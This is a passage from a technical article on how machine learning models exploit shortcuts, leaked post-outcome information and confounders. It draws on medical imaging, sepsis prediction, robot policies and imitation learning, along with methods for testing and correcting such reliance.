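On that test set, a standard network (ResNet-50) had an average accuracy of 68.5%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 20.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same design with chest X-rays, where the target was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex, gave an average accuracy of 65.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 25.9%.

A low score can also mean that one group is harder to classify. To check for this, the tester can compare the model with one trained on balanced data, which had a much higher worst-group accuracy in these experiments. The more serious weakness is that the tester has to choose the right groups. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains among the documented cases. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, and models have used the drain as a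 proxy for the condition. Such a model could score well for each sex and each hospital. Testing it on patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, and who therefore still need treatment, would expose the problem.

Checking whether the cue can be read from a model's internal features can't replace the behavioural test, because a network can encode a patient's sex without using it to predict disease. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the features of their chest X-ray networks. It did almost as well on the network trained on balanced data (AUC 0.909) as on the one with the shortcut (AUC 0.924).

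### Crossing the cue and the target

Groups found in existing data may differ in many ways besides the cue. A tester who controls the conditions can instead create the missing combinations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026) does this with robots that receive a written instruction and camera images. During training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A, and instruction B with cue B. The crossed trials pair each instruction with the other cue. A robot that has learned the intended rule carries out the instruction. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot instead attempts the task paired with the cue in training.

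In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a bowl in two tasks, with the bowl in a different place in each. The cue was the camera's viewpoint. The researchers counted a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl location when it first closed. They trained each model three times and ran 40 trials for each of the four combinations of task and viewpoint, so each training run had 80 crossed trials. The table gives average percentages for the largest difference in viewpoint. The last column is the remainder after subtracting successes and shortcuts.

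| Model | Matched trials: success | Crossed trials: success | Crossed trials: followed the cue | Crossed trials: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 | 51 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34 | 4 | 17 | 79 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A crossed test is more informative than a simple drop in accuracy because a model that follows the cue makes a specific, predictable error. SmolVLA and π0 both did reasonably well in matched trials and failed nearly all the crossed ones, but π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time and SmolVLA never did.

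A cue can still have an effect when the shortcut rate is zero. When the researchers changed SmolVLA's training to make the images a less reliable guide to the task, its success in crossed trials rose from 10% to 73%. The viewpoint had apparently been interfering with the task without sending the robot to the other bowl.

All six models learned from demonstrations of the same two tasks, so auditing the dataset could not have predicted which ones would follow the cue. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in its pretrained image-and-language model. Results also varied between training runs of the same model. SmolVLA-VLM's shortcut rate averaged 17% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so a tester who trained it only once could easily have seen no shortcut.

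The researchers repeated the test on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the left-hand task always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right-hand task with a green cup and no towel. SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in every matched trial and followed the cues in all 40 crossed trials. When cup colour was the only cue, it followed the cue in 17.5% of crossed trials and succeeded in 57.5%.

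Running a robot hundreds of times is slow, so they also devised a measure that needs only the first camera image of each trial. It compares the model's internal state h in a crossed trial with its average states in the two kinds of matched trial, one with the same instruction (c_task) and one with the same cue (c_cue):

action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin is positive when the state is closer to the one that goes with the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, the margin's rank correlation with the shortcut rate was 0.83. Both measures require a cue that the tester already knows and can vary independently of the task. The experiments covered only pairs of tasks.

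### Changing one input at a time

Testers who cannot collect crossed cases can edit existing ones. X-rays usually carry a small marker for the left or right side of the body, and in the COVID-19 data its style differed between sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. To check whether the model was responding to any pasted patch, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

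The edit also has to leave the intended evidence intact. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested detectors of synthetic speech. In a widely used training set, real and fake recordings differ in the silences around the speech. Silence contains little trace of how a voice was generated, so adding it should not affect a detector that uses the voice. Removing all frequencies below 2 kHz from real and fake recordings made every detector worse, but Rubio and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of a shortcut, because that band also contains genuine signs of synthesis.

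Adding four seconds of silence to the start of the fake recordings raised one detector's error score from 0.004 to about 0.26. For a detector whose training had included randomly trimmed silences, the score rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The first score grew by a factor of more than 60 and the second by only about half, but these ratios exaggerate the difference because the first detector started with so low a score. The first detector clearly relied more on the shortcut, but even with the shortcut broken it did no worse than the second.

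Newer tools generate the edited input. The model *RoentMod* (2026) alters chest X-rays so that testers can look for shortcuts in the networks that interpret them. Generated edits can change several things at once. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and it altered the lungs, the markers and the image borders together. Their classifiers then usually predicted the opposite class, which showed that they relied on some of the altered features, but the test did not show which ones.

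Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, compare two kinds of edit in models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein. Binding should depend mainly on the protein's *pocket*, the part where the drug attaches. They alter some of the amino acids in the pocket, then the same number elsewhere in the protein, and leave the drug unchanged. After repeating this with different selections, they take the median change in the model's output for each kind of edit, m_pocket and m_elsewhere, and combine the two in a "reasoning score":

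|m_pocket| / (|m_pocket| + |m_elsewhere|)

If the median change is 0.2 for edits in the pocket and 0.3 for edits elsewhere, the score is 0.4. A score above 0.5 means that edits in the pocket have the larger effect. The audit used 3,044 drug–protein pairs to test three models, each trained five times. Each edit either masked an amino acid or replaced it with a chemically similar one.

| Model | AUC | Reasoning score | Masking only | Replacement only |
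|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

TAPB was the most sensitive to the pocket, although DeepDTA was the most accurate. TAPB is also the only one of the three models with an attention mechanism that takes account of the protein. The models ranked in the same order for both kinds of edit, so the comparison is fairly reliable.

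Whether a score is above or below 0.5 is less informative. With masking alone, even TAPB scores below 0.5. Amino acids in the pocket are mostly adjacent in the sequence, while those altered elsewhere are scattered, and scattered edits may disrupt more of the model's input. The median also keeps the direction of each change, so a model can get a low score even if altering the pocket changes its predictions strongly, raising some and lowering others. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge the difference in spacing and describe the score as sensitivity relative to an assumed pocket. They did not test whether models with low scores fail on proteins from another dataset, a failure that would make the reliance a shortcut.

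### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an input by its influence on the prediction. Many methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Testers can make a map without a suspected cue or new data, so maps are a convenient source of hypotheses. The COVID-19 maps often highlighted the side markers and the edges of the image, so DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers.

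Saliency maps are much weaker evidence of what a model uses. Tarantino and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others, who found that some maps hardly changed when they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Such a map mostly reflects the image rather than what the network learned. Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. For example, if a network diagnoses COVID-19 from the sharpness of an X-ray, its map can highlight the lungs because they are as sharp or blurred as the rest of the image.

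Hill and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) recounts that the network was moderately accurate and that its attribution maps were misleading. Nothing in a knee records this preference, so the network presumably used proxies for it, such as the type of patient or the place that took the X-ray. Software can draw an attribution map for any trained network, and highlighted anatomy is no evidence that the anatomy is related to the target.

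Achara and colleagues try to make maps more useful by comparing them across models instead of inspecting them one at a time. Their method, OSCAR, uses the network under test, a second network trained on balanced data to predict the same target, and a third that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. For every test image, the method divides each network's map into regions and ranks them by importance. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one overall ranking per network. A regression then removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain from the rankings of the other two networks. The correlation between the two remainders indicates how far the tested network relies on the same regions as the attribute network, beyond the overlap expected from the task itself.

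For ResNet-50 networks with strong shortcuts, this correlation was 0.96 on faces and 0.91 on chest X-rays. It was 0.89 for a three-dimensional version trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. High values alone might only mean that the two networks rely on the same regions for different reasons. Achara and colleagues obtained better evidence by adding exceptions to the training data, up to 40% of the total. The correlation then fell towards zero on chest X-rays and below zero on faces, while worst-group accuracy rose.

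They also used the maps to reduce the influence of the flagged regions on the network's predictions. On faces, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at about 21%, so the flagged regions did contain the shortcut. On chest X-rays, the gain was much smaller, from 25.9% to 30.3%, and another network, InceptionV3, got slightly worse. Signs of a patient's sex are probably spread across much of a chest X-ray, for instance in the shadow of breast tissue, so reducing the influence of a small region would not remove them.

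OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute, roughly aligned images and enough balanced data to train two more networks. Anyone who has all this can already measure worst-group accuracy, which is simpler and tests the model's behaviour directly. The maps also show where the cue is, but this helps least in images like chest X-rays, where the cue is diffuse and hardest for people to see.

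## Downstream variables and information from after the outcome

The cues in the previous section, such as an X-ray marker or a camera's viewpoint, predict the target but are neither its causes nor its effects. An effect of the target is harder to judge because it carries real information about the target, often more than the causes do.

Suppose a cause X has variance 1, the target Y is X plus noise of variance 1, and a downstream variable D is Y plus noise of variance 0.25. A model that uses only X does best by predicting that Y equals X. Its mean squared error is then 1, the variance of everything else that influences Y. D also reflects those other influences, because they affect it through Y.

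The best way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for X and 4 for D:

prediction = (1 × X + 4 × D) / (1 + 4) = 0.2X + 0.8D

The error falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A model that uses only D has an error of 0.22, so the cause adds little once D is available.

The training biases described earlier do not cause this result. With unlimited data and no penalty, 0.2 and 0.8 are the correct weights for the training domain, and they stay correct as long as D tracks Y in the same way. If the noise in D had a variance of 4, the weights would be reversed and the error would be 0.8. In practice, effects are often better predictors than causes because a target tends to have many causes, most of them unrecorded, while one good measurement of an effect reflects all of them.

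### Two ways to fail

A model that puts a weight of 0.8 on D can fail because D doesn't exist yet when someone needs the prediction. This problem is called *leakage*, which means that the training data contain information the model won't have when it is used. The model can also fail when D is available but its relationship to Y has changed, for instance because another hospital orders the test for different patients. Testing on held-out data from the training domain won't reveal either problem.

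The case for removal is much stronger with leakage. A column that will be empty when the model is used can't improve its predictions, so deleting it loses no real accuracy. Deleting a variable that will be available may reduce accuracy, and in benchmarks that loss can be large.

Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, give a simple example of leakage in predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. The AUC was 0.76 with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and 0.64 without it. Patients usually go on a ventilator after they enter intensive care, so only the lower figure is relevant to a doctor deciding whom to admit.

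They mainly criticized a published model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure. These inputs were available at prediction time, but patients taking these drugs may already have had the condition without a recorded diagnosis. The model would then be finding patients whose diagnosis was missing from their records, and the doctor who prescribed the drug would learn nothing from it.

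Information can leak the label without being downstream of the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe datasets in which positive cases run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while negative cases run from admission to discharge. Time since admission and events that usually happen near discharge then reveal the label, even if sepsis caused neither.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how accurate a model can become through leakage. They predicted death in hospital for 422,534 admissions using only the diagnostic codes for the same admission, which staff finalise after the patient has left. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than published models scored on the same data with much more of the record.

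Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes that raised the predicted risk most. A less obvious leak was a superficial injury to the cornea, which was the 17th most important input in one model, perhaps because clinicians record minor injuries when a patient is otherwise stable. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes, although the documentation for both databases warns against it.

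### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before their doctors would notice it. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model for this purpose, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a logistic regression that uses inputs including antibiotics to give each inpatient a risk score every 20 minutes.

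A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture usually suspects an infection already. If the order is in the record when a sepsis model runs, the model isn't using data from the future. But the model is meant to be used before anyone suspects sepsis, when there is no order yet.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each with an earlier cut-off. The signs of suspicion they counted were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis.

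| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

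An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, so those inputs don't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results, because it used each hospitalisation's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within hours, while the others stayed for days and had more chances to get a high score. The extra drop of 0.06 is therefore better evidence of reliance on clinicians' orders than the AUC of 0.47.

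The Epic sepsis model also gave little early warning in tests elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how the test defines the onset of sepsis. After an earlier test found version 1 less accurate than Epic had reported, the researcher Karandeep Singh said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined onset differently. A common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection, which researchers usually infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians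 read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A test that counts every score up to that onset can therefore include scores from hours when a good doctor would already have started treatment.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, used Sepsis-3 as the target, and let each health system train the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients without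 that restriction.

This is a real improvement, but the study doesn't show that better inputs caused it, because all four systems had also trained version 2 locally. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list medication administration and procedures among version 2's inputs, so clinicians' decisions can still influence the score. They ran the model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing its scores to clinicians, so alerts could not prompt the orders that define the target. For Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 and didn't fall when they excluded scores produced after the first culture or antibiotic order. This is only weakly reassuring because they defined Sepsis-3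 onset as the time of a culture or antibiotics. When they excluded scores produced after the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. Another accuracy measure, which tends to rise with the share of patients who have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so this exclusion probably also changed the mix of patients.

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2 as of August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

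### Backward baselines

Kamran and colleagues measured how much accuracy remained without information from after a certain moment. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, instead measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from background variables, W, that were settled before the individual had any influence on them, such as place of birth or parents' education. These variables are upstream of the target, so the method doesn't detect leakage. It addresses a different way of misreading accuracy, because a model that seems to predict what people will do may only be reflecting their backgrounds.

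A model can still rely on the background variables W after they are deleted from its inputs, because the remaining features usually reveal much of W. Hardt and Kim instead compare the model with two *backward baselines*. The backward prediction baseline is the error of the best prediction of the target from W alone. The backward rounding baseline is the error of the best prediction of the model's output from W. If W predicts the output almost perfectly, the model adds little information beyond W.

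The two are closely related for squared error. Let h be the model's prediction and g the average of Y among people with the same background. Suppose that, within each background group, the model's predictions are right on average and its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. Then:

average of (Y − g)² = average of (Y − h)² + average of (h − g)²

The rounding baseline equals the error of the background alone minus the model's error. An auditor can calculate this baseline from W and the model's outputs without knowing any outcomes.

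If X in the opening example is the background variable, then g = X and h = 0.2X + 0.8D, and the equation becomes 1 = 0.2 + 0.8. The 0.8 is accuracy that the background can't explain. It would be just as large if D were a leak, so a model can beat its backward baselines without being able to predict the outcome in advance.

Hardt and Kim applied the method to two American household surveys. They used the first, which covered 28,512 people, to predict who would use more than a set amount of health care in a year. Models that used only demographic variables, such as age, race, education and language, nearly matched models that used every feature. They used the second to predict from one wave of interviews whether a household's income would exceed three times the poverty line in the next. They conclude that background contributed significantly to the predictions in both.

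Hardt and Kim also audited COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, without access to its training data. The number of prior convictions seemed to account for all of the score's predictive power. This is weaker evidence about the role of background than the survey results are, because a conviction partly reflects what the person did. Hardt and Kim accept that the choice of W is open to debate and that timing alone can't settle it.

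They are concerned with how people use the scores, and don't regard correlations with background as spurious or as something to remove. If a model's predictions contain no information beyond W, choosing individuals by score within a background group is no better than choosing them at random, and help aimed at the whole group would work just as well.

### The imitator that could see the brake light

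A downstream variable can be available at prediction time and still mislead a model once the model starts to act. In *imitation learning*, the target is an expert's action, which the model learns to predict from what the expert could see. The model then takes the actions it predicts.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two models that learn to drive. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both imitate the recorded driver accurately. On the road, the masked model brakes for pedestrians. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after the car brakes, it fails to brake when it should.

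Braking turns on the brake light, but the light still predicts the next action very well because braking continues for a while. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and in 100 seconds the driver brakes once, for five seconds. A model that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only 2 of the 1,000 frames, when braking starts and when it stops, but it would never start to brake if it drove by itself.

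The car is a thought experiment. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with and without the previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this input appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both cases. All the models had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted for themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

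They found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving game. A model given the car's past positions predicted the held-out driving data better than one without them, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (an average of 6.5 against 3.4, though with wide variation).

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the failure to feedback-driven shift, in which the imitator's actions lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Experiments by de Haan and colleagues show that feedback doesn't fully explain the failure, because imitators without the extra input also acted on their own predictions and did much better. Still, without feedback, relying on the previous action would have done no harm. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual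 Imitation* also describes a related "inertia problem", in which a model that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It reports that these failures have so far required either separate fixes, none shown to transfer to another case, or expensive help from an expert during training.

### Removal in practice

The standard protection against leakage is a time cut-off, which keeps only the data that were in the record at the moment of prediction. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the system stored each item, because other timestamps may show when an event happened rather than when staff could have read about it.

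*Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* keeps only the diagnostic codes flagged "present on admission", and also drops the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. But Ramadan and colleagues point out that staff add the flag after assigning the codes. The flag shows that the patient had the condition on arrival, but doesn't show whether anyone knew about it then.

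Sometimes the better fix is to change the outcome the model predicts. When a family decides to withdraw a ventilator, the staff already expect the patient to die, so a model that predicts death at that point is only detecting the decision. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* suggests that the model could instead predict an earlier event, contact with palliative care.

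Cut-offs can also remove useful information. For models that use clinical notes, *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) recommends repeating every analysis without the last 24 hours of each admission, and again without the last 48, because notes from those hours often record decisions about a death that staff already expect. It acknowledges that, for patients who die, useful warning signs are also most likely to appear in those hours.

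Dropping columns is simpler, but it works only if the designer finds all the relevant ones. Suppose the opening example also has a second effect of the target, with a noise variance of 0.5. After the designer deletes D, the model still relies mainly on a downstream variable, with a weight of 0.67 on this second effect and 0.33 on the cause, and its error is 0.33. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, so the designer needs to know how each input relates to the outcome over time. Implausibly high accuracy or a strange list of important inputs can still be a reason to check for leakage.

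The equivalent for models that learn by imitation is to mask the history by hiding the dashboard, the past positions or the previous action. This also has a drawback, because a driver's history contains useful information.

De Haan and colleagues developed a way to learn which inputs to mask. They trained one network with a different random subset of its inputs hidden each time, so that it could act with any subset. They then ran it on the task with various masks and fit a linear model to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the reward. In the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, the imitator performed as well with this method as it did without the extra input, whereas random masking during training alone did not help.

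The method requires inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix the inputs of one control task, the reward after 30 attempts was −145, compared with −137 for the unmixed inputs. The method also requires a setting where a bad policy can fail safely, such as a simulator rather than a public road.

### Predicting a cause from its effects

Removing downstream variables makes sense only if the remaining variables predict the outcome well enough to be useful. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, abnormal test results and marks on a scan. Without these, a model would have only risk factors such as age, family history and past exposures. A doctor can use risk factors to judge who is likely to fall ill, but seldom to determine whether a patient is ill now. Researchers call tasks like this, in which a model predicts a cause from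 its effects, *anticausal*.

Using effects is legitimate here because they exist when the doctor needs the answer. But the same variable can be a sound input for one question and a leak for another. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) finds that many models use the laboratory values by which doctors define the disease. Such a model can automate the classification of current patients, but its accuracy is not evidence that it can predict who will develop the disease later. In an extreme case, according to *Label leakage unmasked* (2026), the inputs to some autism screening models include the questionnaire answers from which a fixed rule produced the label, so the models only reconstruct the rule.

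The probability of an effect given its cause can also stay the same across settings while the probability of the cause given the effect changes. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, wherever they live. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those with the symptom have the disease. Where 1% of patients have it, the share falls to about 8%. The model estimates P(disease | symptom), which differs between the clinics even though P(symptom | disease) does not. A designer who knows the new disease rate can correct the predictions with Bayes' rule and keep the symptom as an input.

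The correction is harder when the symptom has another cause whose relationship to the disease also changes. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, study this problem with Parkinson's disease, which they detect from accelerometer recordings of movement. Age affects both movement and the risk of Parkinson's, and its correlation with the disease also depends on who ends up in the dataset. With one movement feature D and age Z, their linear model is:

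D = aZ + bY + noise

They estimate a from the training data and subtract aZ from the feature, which leaves the effect of the disease and the noise. They do the same for new patients. Adjusting only the training data isn't enough, because the new patients' movements would still contain the effect of age, and the error would then depend on how age and disease are correlated among those patients.

To test the method, they reversed the correlation between age and Parkinson's in one of two test sets. Accuracy fell considerably less with their method than with several others that adjusted only the training data. The method requires every new patient's age and assumes that age and Parkinson's affect movement the same way in every population.

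## Confounders and the difference between deleting and adjusting

If a confounder affects the target directly, deleting it from a model's inputs makes the model rely less on causes, because training shifts the confounder's effect onto the inputs that correlate with it. Designers sometimes delete confounders expecting the opposite result.

Suppose a confounder Z has variance 1, a feature X is Z plus noise of variance 1, and the target Y is X plus Z plus noise of variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. A linear model with both inputs gives each a weight of 1, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise in Y.

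If the designer deletes Z, the best weight on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 3/2. The error rises to 1.5, and the model overstates the effect of X by half. Now suppose someone sets X independently of Z, keeping the variance of X at 2. The error of the model without Z rises to 2.5. The noise contributes 1, the missing Z contributes 1 and the excess weight on X contributes 0.5. The model with Z still has an error of 1.

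Z is itself a causal parent of Y here, so a designer cannot both keep every cause and delete every confounder.

### Omitted variable bias

This error in the weight on X is called *omitted variable bias*. In a linear model, it equals the effect of Z on Y multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts Z from X. In the example, the bias is 1 × ½ = ½, which raises the weight from 1 to 1.5.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version that covers any kind of input, including images. They assume that X and Z make separate contributions to the average of Y:

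E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)

Here β₀ is a constant, and both contributions average zero. With unlimited data and squared error, a model trained without Z learns, apart from the constant:

f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

The best prediction from X alone is the average of Y over all cases with the same X. f_X(X) is identical in those cases, so averaging leaves it unchanged, but f_Z(Z) can vary, so averaging replaces it with its average given X. In the example, the best estimate of Z from X is X/2, so the model learns X + X/2. The bias disappears only if the average of f_Z(Z) is the same for every value of X, as when X and Z are independent.

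Image networks usually omit confounders because they receive only pixels, while the patient's age and sex stay in a separate table. Pfeuffer and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex correlates with misuse for social reasons, and a scan reveals sex fairly well. The network therefore assigns a higher risk to any brain that looks male, even one without changes related to the disorder.

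They argue that shortcut learning in general should count as omitted variable bias, which seems too broad. In the logistic regression experiment by Puli and colleagues, one column predicted the label perfectly, so the shortcut added no information about the label and the formula implies no bias. The trained model relied on the shortcut anyway. Omitted variable bias explains the shortcuts that would remain with unlimited data.

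### Labels with no effect of their own

Deletion makes more sense for a variable that predicts the target without influencing it. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner. The scanner's label then predicts disease but doesn't cause it, and another hospital may assign patients differently. Deleting the label reduces accuracy somewhat at the first hospital but removes a relationship that could fail at the second.

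Deleting a confounder works only if the other inputs don't encode it. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray itself almost every time, so leaving out a column with the hospital's name would have changed very little.

Research on discrimination encountered this problem early. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) lists "redundant encoding" among the ways a decision rule can discriminate while ignoring the protected attribute. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a combination of individually harmless features, such as a browsing history. Removing the obvious proxies as well may not be enough. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed gender and race from the data, and in one dataset also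 removed the features most correlated with them. Classifiers could still predict a person's group well, and the decision models became less accurate and no fairer.

Re-encoding a deleted variable can help or harm, depending on what that variable does. Suppose the designer deletes Z from the example but keeps a proxy, W, equal to Z plus noise of variance 0.1. The best weights are then 1.08 on X and 0.83 on W, and the error is 1.08, so the proxy recovers almost all the accuracy lost by deleting Z. An equally good proxy for the scanner label would preserve the shortcut.

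### Why uncorrelated predictions are not enough

A network can infer a deleted variable Z from other inputs, so many methods instead try to make the network's predictions uncorrelated with Z. Some regress Z out of the predictions or the learned features after training. Adversarial training penalises the network when a second network can infer Z from its features. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that such methods usually fail to recover the effect of X.

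Their proof splits f_X(X) into two parts. The first is the part that Z predicts, E[f_X(X) | Z]. They call it mediated because it includes any influence of Z on Y that passes through X. The rest is the residual effect. In the example, the effect of X is X itself, the mediated part is Z, and the residual effect is X − Z, which is the noise in X.

Let g be any prediction whose average is zero at every value of Z. Then:

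average of (g − f_X)² = average of (g − residual effect)² + average of (mediated part)²

There is no cross term because g and the residual effect both average zero at every value of Z, so their difference is uncorrelated with anything that depends on Z alone. The last term, which is 1 in the example, doesn't depend on g, so training can't reduce it. A method that removes all correlation with Z can at best find the residual effect, and it discards the mediated part even when that part is real.

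Many methods don't find the residual effect either. The model that learned 1.5X without Z has an average of 1.5Z given Z, and subtracting that average leaves 1.5(X − Z). This result is uncorrelated with Z, but X still has the inflated weight of 1.5. An auditor who checked only for correlation with Z would approve it.

Adversarial training avoids the inflated weight because it applies the constraint during training. But the network's only input is X, so it can't subtract the mediated part unless it can compute that part from X. In the example, the predictions of a linear model of X alone are uncorrelated with Z only if its weight is zero, which leaves an error of 6, the whole variance of Y.

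Both kinds of method work when the network can compute Z exactly from the image. For example, dermatologists often mark suspicious moles before photographing them, and the mark is clearly visible in the picture. Both methods then recover the residual effect, which is what a designer wants if the mark has nothing to do with the disease.

Age and sex are different, because a scan reveals them only partly and their mediated effects may matter medically. For example, age-related brain changes may themselves raise the risk of disease. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) raises this objection to strict age invariance in medical imaging and proposes flattening the main age trend while preserving more complex age information. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) warns that hiding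 a sensitive attribute may also hide closely related features, which can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

### Control variables in a neural network

The classical remedy is to keep Z in the model as a *control variable* while estimating the effect of X. In a linear model, this is equivalent to subtracting from both X and Y whatever Z predicts, then regressing what remains of Y on what remains of X. In the example, what remains of X is its own noise, and what remains of Y is that noise plus Y's own, so the slope is 1. Z has to be regressed out before the weight is estimated, because doing it afterwards leaves the weight at 1.5.

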